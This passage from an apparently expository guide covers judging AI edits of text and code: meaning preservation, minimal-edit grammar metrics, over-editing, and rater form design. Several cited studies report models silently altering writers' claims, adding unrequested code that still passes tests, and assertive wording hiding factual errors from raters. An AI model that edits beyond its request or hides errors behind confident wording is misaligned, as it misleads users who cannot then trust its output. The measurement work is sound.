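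The student changed the argument most. This was legitimate, because the argument was the student's own and an expert had just suggested improvements, but it makes students' revisions a poor standard for what an editor may do to someone else's text. The student's revision also shows that a person can change the meaning substantially while leaving most sentences alone. Both of the model's versions kept the writer's position but altered details, and even the grammar edit turned a statement about electric cars into a condition.

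Some of the models' other changes were much worse. One student wrote in a first draft that "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready". In a grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed this to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, America is not ready" and added a condition about implementing the cars efficiently. The edit reversed the first claim and strengthened the second by dropping "perhaps". The new version barely makes sense, because benefits at least as great as the drawbacks are not a reason to think America is unready.

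Examples like this are better evidence than the embeddings because anyone can check them. Abdulhai and colleagues say that the models frequently changed a writer's conclusion. Finding out how often would require comparing the claims in all 86 essays before and after editing. Preferably, the edits would be made without the expert's comments and under an instruction that really asked for minimal changes.

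The study's widely quoted finding about neutral essays comes from a different task, in which Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness and allowed 55 of them to use a model. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without a model. Heavy users mostly had the model generate text, so the result is little evidence about editing. They also chose how much to rely on the model, and people without strong opinions may have relied on it more.

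### Stronger models and longer documents

All three models in the essay study were small, fast versions, and a stronger model might make fewer mistakes. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models, including three of the strongest at the time, on documents from 52 fields, ranging from recipes and fiction to accounts and computer code.

The method used by Laban and colleagues needs no reference answer. A model first makes an edit, such as splitting an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a fresh session, it is told to undo that edit by merging the files in date order. A perfect model would recover the original document, so any difference is an error. The researchers ran ten of these round trips in a row, for 20 edits in total, and scored how much of the original survived.

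| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |

The three models lost an average of 25% over 20 edits, and all 19 lost an average of 50%. Most of the damage came from a few large failures. For example, GPT 5.4 lost at least 10 points on the first round trip alone in 13.9% of its runs, while other round trips were nearly perfect. So a rater who checks a few good edits can't assume the next one is good too.

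The kind of damage also changed as models improved. Laban and colleagues counted the parts of a document, such as the ingredients in a recipe, before and after editing. With $n_{\text{ref}}$ parts in the original, $n_{\text{gen}}$ in the result and a score of $s$, they split the loss into two components:

$$c = \min\left(\frac{n_{\text{gen}}}{n_{\text{ref}}},\,1\right), \qquad \text{deletion} = 1 - c, \qquad \text{corruption} = c - s$$

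If a recipe goes from ten ingredients to nine and scores 0.7, 0.1 of the loss is deletion and 0.2 is corruption. Deletion accounted for 70–73% of the loss for the weak models GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but 22–27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. A missing section may be obvious from the length of the document, but a wrong amount is harder to notice because everything appears to be there. The formula also counts a dropped ingredient as corruption if the model invents another to replace it, because the total stays the same. A rater who compared the two versions in both directions would record one claim lost and one added.

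Laban and colleagues found that even the strongest models of early 2026 altered content without being asked to, and that the alterations accumulated when nobody checked them. Their results don't show how often a strong model changes the meaning when it proofreads a letter, because the tasks were substantial reorganisations. They excluded requests such as "improve the writing style" because these can't be reversed exactly. The score also doesn't distinguish errors made in the original edit from errors made in undoing it. Newer models may do better, since scores within the GPT family rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months.

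### What similarity scores miss

Comparing claims by hand is slow, so researchers often use an automatic score instead. A common one is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two texts, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. It detects changes of subject well. But a text that recommends buying bins and one that recommends waiting can score as very similar, because they share a subject and most of their words.

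Automatic training can have the same weakness. Ziegenbein and colleagues treated an edit as preserving meaning if the sentences before and after it had a similarity above 0.6757, a threshold they chose so that 99% of human edits in a large dataset would pass. This is a sensible way to reject wild rewrites, but deleting "may" from a long sentence would probably pass, because the rest of the sentence stays the same.

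Laban and colleagues tested several automatic scores against their own, which came from a program written for each field. For recipes, the program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and compares them one by one. The score stays the same if 200 g of butter becomes 0.2 kg, but drops a lot if it becomes 800 g. This is close to a claim-by-claim comparison, and a program can do it because recipes have a predictable structure.

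The other scores matched these results only moderately. The best was GPT 5.4's rating, from 0 to 100, of how closely two documents matched in meaning. Its ranking of the documents had a correlation of 0.634 with their ranking by field-specific score. The correlation fell to 0.474 for pairs within about 20% of each other in length, where missing text no longer made the answer obvious.

Embeddings and model judges overrated damaged documents that still looked like the originals, while methods that compare characters or word sequences penalised harmless rewording. Laban and colleagues didn't collect human ratings, so their results can't show whether people would have done better.

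People also miss changes. Someone checking long accounts can easily overlook a 3 that has become an 8, whereas a program that lists every changed character will find it. A person may also miss the removal of a "perhaps" because the prose is fluent. But only a reader who understands the note about the bins can tell that "cut litter" implies a cause, or that replacing "before" with "and" would have the council spend money too soon.

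A project can have a program list every difference between the two texts and highlight those that involve numbers, names, negatives, or hedges such as "may" and "about". The rater then decides how each difference affects the author's claims, and still reads both texts in full for changes of emphasis and stance. If a difference affects no claim, the rater counts the meaning as preserved, even if they dislike the new wording. Whether the requester permitted the change is a separate judgement.

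## Judging a request for minimal edits

An edit can keep every claim in a text and still fail because the model changed more than the requester asked it to. Suppose a student asks a model to correct only the mistakes in a cover letter. The model fixes all six mistakes but also rewords half the sentences, and a rater may well find the result better written than the original.

The student may be less pleased. The letter no longer sounds like her, which could be awkward at the interview. She also has to reread all of it, because any reworded sentence might now claim something she didn't mean. If the model had corrected only the six mistakes, she would have had six places to check. It's also hard for her to tell which mistakes to avoid next time, because a verb the model corrected looks just like one it replaced for variety.

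Researchers have long studied such requests as grammatical error correction. *The CoNLL-2013 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (2013), for example, describes a competition to build programs that correct errors in essays by learners of English. The field distinguishes minimal-edit correction, which fixes errors and keeps the original phrasing, from fluency correction, which rewrites a text until it sounds natural to a native speaker. According to *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026), language models are good at fluency correction but struggle to make only minimal edits.

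### Four kinds of change

To judge a minimal edit, the rater first reads the original and marks its errors. It's best to do this before seeing the edit, because a smooth new phrase can make an acceptable old one look like a mistake. The rater then compares the two texts with a diff program and sorts each change into one of four kinds.

| Kind | What the change does |
|---|---|
| Required | Fixes an error |
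| Permitted | Isn't needed to fix an error, but falls within the request or settles a point on which authorities differ |
| Preferential | Replaces acceptable wording with wording the editor likes better |
| Harmful | Introduces an error or alters a claim |

Finally, the rater goes back to the errors marked at the start and counts those still in the text. Suppose a gardening club asks a model to "fix the spelling and grammar, nothing else" in this message:

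> We was hoping to hold the plant sale on the first Saturday in June. Last year we had less than ten stalls but sold nearly all the tomatos. Could we have the hall and it's tables from nine?

The model returns:

> We were hoping to hold the plant sale on the first Saturday in June. Last year we had fewer than ten stalls but sold all the tomatoes. Would it be possible to have the hall and it's tables from nine?

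| Change | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "was" to "were" | Required | The verb didn't agree with "we" |
| "less" to "fewer" | Permitted | Some authorities call "less than ten stalls" an error and others accept it |
| "nearly all" to "all" | Harmful | The club had some tomatoes left |
| "tomatos" to "tomatoes" | Required | The word was misspelled |
| "Could we have" to "Would it be possible to have" | Preferential | The original was correct and polite |
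| "it's" left as it was | Missed error | It should be "its" |

The harmful change is small, but it introduces a claim the club didn't make and has no reason to look for. An edit that only corrected "was" and "tomatos" would have been better, even with "it's" still wrong. When neither edit contains a harmful change, the choice depends mainly on how many preferential changes each one makes and how many errors it misses.

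Raters should count edits that make sense only together as one change. If an editor turns "the law's purpose" into "the purpose of the law", for example, a program may show a deletion and an insertion. Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024), in *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, had raters accept linked edits only if all the parts were present. The raters also marked the errors in the original before checking the edits.

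Judging edits one at a time doesn't help much if raters are asked the wrong question. Kobayashi and colleagues had three native English speakers judge 15 versions of learners' sentences: the originals, the output of 12 systems and two sets of human corrections. The raters ranked whole sentences and separately judged individual edits. By both methods, a human fluency rewrite came first, GPT-3.5 came second, and minimal edits by experts came fifth, close to several of the systems. But for each edit, the raters had to say whether they would apply it to improve the original, not whether the original needed it, so a change that only reflects preference can easily pass.

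The same raters agreed less about edits than about whole sentences, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.28 for edits and 0.41 for sentences. Sorting changes therefore doesn't guarantee agreement, but it does show which change two raters disagree about, so they can check a dictionary, a style guide or the request.

### Precision, recall and F0.5

For a minimal edit, precision, $P$, is the share of the editor's changes that were required, and recall, $R$, is the share of the text's errors that the editor fixed. The rater should leave permitted changes out of the calculation, since the editor was free to make them or not. The counts for the gardening club's model give a precision of 2/4 and a recall of 2/3.

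Now suppose a text has ten errors and two editors correct it.

| | Editor A | Editor B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 8 | 25 |
| Correct changes | 7 | 9 |
| Unneeded changes | 1 | 16 |
| Errors missed | 3 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.875 | 0.36 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| F0.5 | 0.83 | 0.41 |

A rater who sees only the two finished texts may choose B, because it has one error left where A has three, and the 16 unneeded changes may have made it more pleasant to read. But the requester who gets B has to check those 16 changes, even though none of them fixed an error.

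The last row combines precision and recall into one score, giving more weight to precision:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P\,R}{0.25\,P + R}$$

Kobayashi and colleagues give two reasons for this weighting. In practice, leaving an error alone usually does less damage than making a wrong correction, and teachers want to avoid giving language learners wrong feedback. The effect of the weighting is easier to see when the formula uses the counts themselves. With $c$ correct changes out of $m$, in a text with $n$ errors, it becomes:

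$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,c}{m + 0.25\,n}$$

Every extra change increases the denominator, so a doubtful change is worth making only if its chance of being correct is greater than $c/(m + 0.25n)$. For editor A, that is 7/10.5, or 67%. Under the more familiar F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, the threshold would be 7/18, or 39%. An editor scored on F0.5 should therefore leave a phrase alone when it's about as likely to be right as wrong.

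Some requesters would choose a different weighting. Someone about to print 5,000 leaflets may worry more about a missed error than about checking a few extra changes. But B would still lose unless recall counted about 2.3 times as much as precision.

F0.5 also weights all errors equally, so a missing comma counts as much as a missing "not". An editor who makes no correct changes scores zero, whether they left the text alone or added many errors. F0.5 is a useful summary of many edits, but for a single text the rater should look at the changes themselves.

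### Matching changes to a reference

Sorting changes by hand is slow, so researchers usually have a program compare the edited text with a reference, a version that a person has corrected. The program first has to work out what the model changed, because models normally return only the finished sentence. There may be several ways to divide up the same difference. For example, turning "he have went" into "he has gone" could count as one change of two words or two changes of one word each.

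*Better Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (Dahlmeier and Ng, 2012) introduced MaxMatch, or M2, a program that divides an edit into separate changes in the way most favourable to the editor. It lines up the words of the original and edited sentences using Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Then it searches for the sequence of changes that overlaps most with the changes in the reference. If the reference treats "have went" as a single error, M2 will count the correction as one change.

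A later program, ERRANT, uses linguistic information to line up the words and extract the changes. It assigns each change to one of 25 categories, such as punctuation or determiners, so researchers can score each type of error separately. M2 originally reported F1, but researchers now normally report F0.5 with either program.

Both programs penalise a valid correction that isn't in the reference. *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction* (Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a learner who wrote that social media "becomes more and more significant role". An editor could write "plays a more and more significant role" or "becomes more and more significant". If the reference contains only one of these, the programs count the other as both a wrong change and a missed error. One such mismatch would lower editor A's score from 0.83 to 0.71.

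Even experts often correct the same sentence differently. Sakaguchi and colleagues asked experts to make each sentence grammatical with as few changes as possible. Two experts produced the same sentence only 38.7% of the time, and in half of those cases both left the original unchanged. When the experts could rewrite for fluency, the figure fell to 15.3%.

Human references also miss errors. In *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025) had a Llama model tidy the spacing in three sets of corrected sentences. The model was supposed to leave the words alone, but it changed 6–8% of the sentences in other ways. In one set, the researchers checked all 284 of these sentences and found that 81% had needed the change. The model had over-edited, but a program that scores edits against the references would have counted even the needed corrections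 as unneeded.

A model can have low precision against a reference without over-editing, if it corrects an error in a different way or corrects one that the reference's writer missed. One remedy is to judge whether each edit is valid and add the valid ones to the references, as *JELV* (2025) does automatically.

### Restraining models with instructions

Telling a model to make minimal edits makes it more cautious, but it may also leave more errors in the text. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested seven models on learners' sentences from BEA-2019, a standard collection. In their plain prompt, they asked the model to fix all grammatical and spelling errors. In another, they told it to make minimal, precise edits and not to rewrite or paraphrase. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6 on the development set, which they used to compare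 prompts.

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.6 | 51.1 | 56.2 |
| Minimal-edit instruction | 70.2 | 30.7 | 55.8 |
| The same, with eight worked examples and ERRANT's 25 categories | 66.5 | 41.3 | 59.3 |

For every 100 errors in the references, Opus made about 51 correct changes and 38 that didn't match a reference when given the plain request. The minimal-edit instruction cut these to 31 and 13, but this left 20 more errors uncorrected, and F0.5 hardly changed. Worked examples lowered precision slightly but recovered about half the lost recall, probably because they showed the model what counts as an error. The instruction raised F0.5 by between 1.1 and 10.9 points for the other six models, though their recall fell too.

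Giving the model more sentences at once also reduced over-editing. The small model Qwen3-8B left 43.8% of sentences untouched when it received one per request and 80.7% when it received 120. Karpo and Chernodub conjecture that larger batches spread the model's attention too thin for stylistic rewriting. Very large batches also reduced recall. For the three strongest models, batches of about 15 sentences gave the best F0.5, although the gain over single sentences was small.

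On the separate BEA-2019 test set, Gemini 3.1-Pro scored highest among the prompted systems, with an F0.5 of 78.32. Staruch and colleagues had reached 78.70, the best result for a single model trained for the task. The difference of 0.38 is too small to mean much, because Karpo and Chernodub ran each configuration only once. In the last stage of training, Staruch and colleagues used only sentences that were already correct, so that their model would learn to leave text alone.

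Neither result is comparable with those in the table above. With the prompt in the table's last row, Opus scored 59.3 on the development set and 75.1 on the test set. The batch size also differed, but Karpo and Chernodub found that this had little effect on F0.5 for the strongest models, so most of the difference probably comes from the sentences and their references. They also didn't have anyone read the edits, so their scores measure how well the changes matched the references, not whether the people who wrote the sentences would have wanted them.

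### Code with a known smallest repair

Prose often has no single smallest correction to compare an edit with. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, avoided this problem by studying computer code. They put one or two small bugs in each of 400 short, working programs and asked models to fix them. They knew the smallest repair was to reverse the bugs, which never changed more than two lines. Each program also came with tests, so the researchers could check whether a repair worked.

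One program needed a one-line fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks that no test required. Both its version and the one-line fix passed all five tests, so someone who saw only the test results couldn't have told them apart. But another programmer would have to read the 60 lines before trusting them.

Zhu and colleagues measured the size of each repair by Levenshtein distance, counted in code symbols and words and divided by the length of the longer version. They then subtracted the size of the smallest repair. If the smallest repair changes 2% of a program and the model changes 22%, the excess is 0.20, close to the average of 0.195 across 50 combinations of models and settings.

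Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible lowered the average to 0.131, and the excess fell in all 50 combinations. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points, so editing less didn't make the models worse at fixing code, as it had made them worse at correcting grammar. One likely reason is that these bugs made a program fail its tests, while many errors in learners' writing are debatable, so a cautious model will leave some of them uncorrected.

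The measure matches programmers' judgments. In 100 blind comparisons, three experienced developers chose which repair was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original. When a majority agreed, they chose the repair with the smaller excess about 95% of the time for ease of review and 97% for faithfulness. But a large excess doesn't always mean that a model over-edited. In a separate audit of 100 repairs with a large excess, 82% of those that could be classified contained unnecessary changes, and the rest were valid alternatives. Only one person did the audit, but it suggests that raters still need to look at the changes even when the smallest repair is known.

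The researchers also trained a small model by trial and error, using two kinds of reward. When they rewarded it only for passing the tests, its working repairs still included unneeded changes, with an average excess of 0.189 on unfamiliar types of bug. When they also penalised those changes, the excess fell to 0.050 and slightly more repairs passed.

### The case for fluency

Minimal edits can leave a text grammatical but unnatural. Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault (2017), in *JFLEG*, a collection of corrected learners' sentences, give this example:

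| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| The learner's | "they just creat impression such well that people are drag to buy it." |
| With minimal edits | "They just create an impression so well that people are dragged to buy it." |
| Rewritten for fluency | "They just create such a good impression that people are compelled to buy it." |

Few people would be satisfied with the middle version from an editor. Sakaguchi and colleagues argue that learners ultimately want to sound natural and that correction should aim for this. They asked crowdworkers to rank several versions of each of 300 sentences by how grammatical they were and how well they preserved the meaning, then converted the rankings into scores.

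| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Fluency rewrite by experts | 1.16 |
| Fluency rewrite by non-experts | 0.98 |
| Correction from the original dataset | 0.54 |
| Minimal edit by experts | 0.27 |
| Minimal edit by non-experts | −0.02 |
| Original sentence | −2.93 |

The raters clearly preferred the rewrites, but the experts' minimal edits closed more than three quarters of the gap between the originals and the best rewrites. Like the rater who preferred the student's reworded cover letter, these raters hadn't written the sentences, and nobody told them that a writer wanted to keep the original wording.

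A fluent edit can also hide a change in meaning. One learner wrote "First, advertissment make me to buy some thing unplanly." A system from 2016 turned this into "First, please let me buy something bad", which is better English but not what the learner meant. In a sample of 100 sentences, this system changed the meaning of 15, yet raters in the JFLEG study ranked it above the other three systems.

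In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) object that programs for scoring corrections, such as ERRANT, penalise good rewrites for not matching the reference. Their own scoring model, SURE, doesn't need a reference. They trained it on the choices of three language models that had compared corrections for grammar, faithfulness and fluency.

They tested both methods on the data from Kobayashi and colleagues, including the fluent human corrections. SURE's ranking of the systems correlated with the human ranking of their edits at 0.98, while ERRANT's correlated at −0.58, so ERRANT tended to put the systems in the wrong order. *JELV*'s newer version, which still uses references, reached 0.95. The objection therefore applies most strongly to counting matches with a small set of references, and much less to judging edits in general.

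SURE scores agree well with people's preferences between corrections. They can't show whether a correction did what the writer asked, because they are calculated from the original and the correction, without the request. A rewrite would get the same score whether the writer had asked for a rewrite or only for typos to be fixed.

There's also some reason to doubt how well its training data captures faithfulness. On pairs from the same human data, the majority choice of the three language models matched the human choice on faithfulness only 49% of the time, with a kappa of about zero. Agreement was higher in a small later check, at 21 of 25 cases. Ryu and colleagues also report that people preferred the rewrite in 83.3% of comparisons between a rewrite and another correction but, judging by their figures, there were only 12 such comparisons.

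Including rewrites in the training data made SURE about 2 points more accurate at comparing a rewriting system with a traditional one, but 2 to 4 points less accurate at comparing two traditional systems. We would expect this if people apply different standards to the two kinds of correction.

Fluency edits and minimal edits answer different requests, so the dispute is less fundamental than it looks. An edit that leaves "dragged to buy it" in place has failed if the user asked the model to make the essay sound natural. But when the user asks it to fix only the errors, the model should change nothing else, even if most raters would enjoy a more fluent rewrite more.

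### When the request doesn't say

A request such as "Can you correct my English?" doesn't say how much to change, so the rater has to look for other clues. If the writer mentions an exam or a teacher, minimal edits are more likely to be useful. If the text is an advertisement and nearly every sentence is awkward, correcting only the grammar probably won't be enough.

The JFLEG instructions are a reasonable compromise. People had to make each sentence sound natural to a native speaker while keeping as much of the original wording and structure as possible. In a sample of the results, 69% of corrections contained at least one small grammatical or spelling change and only 25% contained a broader rewrite, so most sentences didn't need much rewriting even when the goal was fluency.

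If the evidence doesn't settle whether the request covers awkward phrases, raters can treat fixing them as permitted and neither reward nor penalize it. An awkward phrase counts as an error only if the intended reader would misunderstand it or get stuck. Replacing a phrase that was already natural still counts as an edit based on personal taste. A model can also leave awkward phrases alone and mention them in a short note.

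When raters compare two edits made for an unclear request, they can judge the pair twice, once as if the requester had asked for minimal edits and once as if they had asked for fluency. If the same edit wins both times, the result doesn't depend on what the requester meant. If the winner changes, as it probably would with editors A and B, the project should record a tie or leave the pair out.

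## Designing the form and choosing the raters

Even if a rater correctly sorts every change in an edit into quality or taste, that distinction is lost when the form asks only for a score from 1 to 5. A low score could reflect poor writing or just a dislike of semicolons. How much taste gets into the labels depends on the questions, their order, what raters know about the source of each text, and who the raters are.

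### Scores, comparisons and ties

Unlike comparisons, scores show whether the better of two texts is good, but raters use scales differently. If a strict rater gives a 3 where a lenient one gives a 4, a model whose texts happen to go to strict raters will look worse than it is. In a comparison, one rater judges both texts, so strictness mostly cancels out.

A form can combine side-by-side comparison with individual scoring. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, showed raters two outputs at a time and had them score each one. They relied on an earlier finding that raters agree most when they see several outputs for the same request and score each one separately.

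Asking raters how strongly they prefer one response brings back some of the problems with scales. Two companies supplied the raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Scale AI's raters tended to call one response "better", while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". The researchers suspect that Scale AI trained its raters to judge more firmly, though Translated's raters may also have had easier requests. A project with several suppliers should therefore give all of them some of the same pairs.

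It's safer to allow ties, because raters who must choose between texts of equal quality fall back on taste, and if most of them share a taste, it will look like a difference in quality. The best argument against ties is that raters may use them to avoid thinking, so the form should require a reason for a tie, as for any other answer. It should also distinguish "equally good" from "equally bad".

### The halo effect

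A single overall score can hide serious faults. Hosking and colleagues had one group of raters score 900 outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, while another group marked ten kinds of error as present or absent. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, far more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the request did.

Separate criteria reveal such faults only if raters judge each one separately. Often they don't, because of the halo effect, in which an overall impression or one noticeable feature affects the scores for everything else.

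Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues (2026), in *Pursuing fair writing assessment*, measured this with 200 trainee teachers, who each scored four stories by sixth-graders learning English. The trainees used nine criteria, each with its own five-point scale. Two experts had already scored the same stories. For each criterion $k$, the researchers estimated how the trainees' score $r_k$ depended on the experts' scores $e$ for all nine criteria. Leaving out random error and differences between raters, the model was:

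$$r_k = b_k\,e_k + \sum_{j \neq k} b_j\,e_j$$

Without a halo effect, the trainees' score for punctuation would depend only on the experts' score for punctuation, and every $b_j$ would be close to zero. But vocabulary and spelling each affected the scores for seven of the other eight criteria. The trainees' scores for grammatical complexity even followed the experts' scores for vocabulary (coefficient 0.32) more closely than the experts' scores for complexity (0.16, not significant).

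Some of this may not be a halo effect. Vocabulary and grammar overlap, and if the experts' grammar scores were slightly inaccurate, their vocabulary scores would pick up part of the effect. Most of the trainees had also never assessed English texts. Since language models rarely misspell words, fluency or layout would be more likely than spelling to trigger a halo effect when people rate their outputs.

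Hosking and colleagues also found signs of a halo effect in ratings of model outputs. They sometimes showed raters a response that the model had written for a different request. These responses were irrelevant but no more likely to be false, and raters had been asked to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them.

Separate boxes can't prevent this, because the rater forms an impression before reaching the first box. A detailed rubric may not help either. In an earlier experiment that Trüb and colleagues review, raters with a rubric still gave good marks for content to a well-spelled text that didn't cover what the task required.

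One way to reduce halo effects is to give different criteria to different raters. Eckes and Jin (2022) note that these effects are typically a problem when one rater gives several scores to the same piece of work. Splitting the criteria keeps a low score for tone from lowering the same rater's score for accuracy. But good prose can still sway someone who judges only accuracy.

Narrower questions may do more to keep a rater's general impression out of the scores. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (Li and Chaturvedi, 2026) found that language models scoring summaries also let other criteria influence their scores. The paper compared two ways of scoring how well a summary agreed with its source. When the model wrote a general analysis and then gave a score, its scores matched human ones much less closely for summaries whose other qualities were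 better or worse than their accuracy. When the model instead split the summary into single facts and checked each against the source, the match with human scores did not drop significantly for those summaries. People may differ from models, but a general impression less easily influences the answer to "Does the source give this date?" than to "How accurate is this?"

### Order, pointers and liking

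Raters should give their overall verdict after they have answered the separate criteria. Someone who has just called a text "much better" has a reason to make the other answers fit. The order of the criteria should vary between raters, so that the same one doesn't always come first and influence the answers to the rest.

The form should require raters to mark the words responsible for any score below the top one. *Text Generation* (2024), a review of research, notes that ratings on a scale often come without an explanation and don't show which part of the text is at fault. Marking the words lets someone else check the judgement. If the fault is an omission, the rater can say what is missing and where it belongs.

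Even with pointers, a rater can decide on impulse and then look for a fault to quote. Pointers also take time. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) describes a detailed method of checking accuracy that produced high agreement but took 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30 per 300-word text, or about $300,000 for 10,000 texts. A project with less money could require pointers for a random sample, without telling raters in advance which texts are in it.

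The form should also include a separate question about which text the rater personally likes. This follows Elbow's distinction between liking and evaluating, and gives raters a place to record a preference that the task doesn't support. The question should come last, but raters should know about it from the start. It is uncertain whether the question keeps taste out of the other answers. A project can test this by giving half its raters a form without the question and comparing the two groups' verdicts on the same pairs.

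### Confident wording and factual errors

A confident tone can make false statements harder to notice. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. The crowdworkers generally missed factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers.

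Answers that sounded more assertive received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that the tone raised the scores, because good answers may sound more assertive. The evidence on missed errors is stronger, but it depends on checks by the researchers, who knew what they were looking for.

The experiment also used old models, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, and there appears to be no direct replication with human raters and current models. The closest later evidence is about models acting as judges. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one of two candidate answers more assertive shifted the judges' verdicts toward it by about 4 to 11 percentage points under the baseline prompt. Another way of prompting the judges reduced the shift to 2 points or less.

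A question such as "Is this factually correct?" partly measures how much the rater trusts the writer. To measure accuracy, a project needs people who have sources and enough time to check individual claims.

### Hiding where a text came from

Raters should know the task brief but not who or what wrote each text. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) report experiments from 2025 that show how much an authorship label can affect judgments. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version in each of the 30 styles. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which of two passages better matched a given style.

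Each participant saw the pairs without labels, with correct labels, or with the human and AI labels swapped. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's passage.

| | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

The people and the models both favoured whichever passage carried the human label, and the effect was 2.5 times as large for the models. The human label named Queneau, so his fame may partly explain the people's preference. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found a similar bias, but this time they tested only models. The size of the effect may also differ for ordinary prose, where readers care less about who wrote it.

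A project should hide labels from model judges as well as people. It should also randomise the order of the pairs and which text appears on the left. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* presents evidence of assimilation, in which a score drifts towards the rater's previous score. If every rater saw the pairs in the same order, the same texts would always benefit.

The wording of a text can also reveal its source. Haverals and Martin deleted phrases such as "Here is the rewritten version" from GPT-4's output. Deleting them makes sense when raters are judging only the passage, but a phrase that the requester would also receive is part of the output and should stay. Raters may still guess the source, as some of Miletić and Falk's did, so the form should end by asking whether they think they know it.

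### Who should rate

Crowd workers are cheap and plentiful, but they can pay attention and still judge poorly. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, workers scored a response written for a different request below the other response over 97% of the time, so most were reading. In the second experiment, workers still overlooked factual errors.

Screening tests can also select for taste. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) admitted only people who matched the majority's choice on at least four of five practice pairs. This was reasonable for that study, where raters judged which of two texts sounded more confident. If they had been judging which text was better written, the same test would have turned away people who didn't share the majority's taste.

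Trained raters apply a common standard more reliably, and a project can recruit them for their knowledge. *HelpSteer3-Preference* required raters to have a relevant degree for scientific tasks and work experience for programming tasks. Much of its high agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.89) may come from filtering, because the researchers calculated kappa after keeping only the three ratings that agreed most for each pair and discarding pairs on which even those three differed widely.

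Professional editors are a good choice for judging minimal edits because they can often tell an error from a legitimate variant. But they earn their living by improving texts and may apply an old employer's house style, so their habits are a risk. Intended readers are the best judges of whether an explanation is clear to them, but they may not notice that it's wrong.

Experts and ordinary readers can also prefer different texts. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), writers and language models imitated 50 famous authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. The 28 experts, from master's programmes in creative writing, and 516 ordinary readers, all college-educated, chose between human and AI excerpts without knowing the sources. They chose once for the closer match to the author's style and once for the better writing.

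The study reports odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing the AI excerpt with the odds of choosing the human one. These can look more dramatic than the choices themselves. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability $p$, they choose the human one with probability $1-p$, so the ratio of the odds is:

$$\text{OR} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that readers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time. They preferred the human excerpt by nearly three to one, whereas the paper describes a preference of up to eightfold. The table's percentages for prompted models come from this formula. Those for fine-tuned models, which had extra training on the author's complete works, are the study's own estimates.

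| Readers and question | Prompted model: odds ratio | AI chosen | Fine-tuned model: odds ratio | AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

For the prompted models, experts and general readers disagreed about which excerpts were better written. Combining their answers would have hidden the disagreement, and the far larger group of general readers could have determined the result. Both groups favoured the fine-tuned models, though the experts did so by a smaller margin.

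The experts also agreed with each other much more than the general readers did. On the quality of the excerpts from prompted models, kappa was 0.41 for the experts and 0.08 for the general readers. The experts may have seen faults that other people missed, or they may have learned the same tastes on similar courses. They had also written the human excerpts, although none of them judged their own. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the general readers' low agreement to diverse tastes, but guessing would also produce low agreement. A publisher of popular fiction may care more about the general readers' choices and a literary magazine about the experts', so a project should decide beforehand which group matters for its task and report the two separately.

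### Calibrating raters

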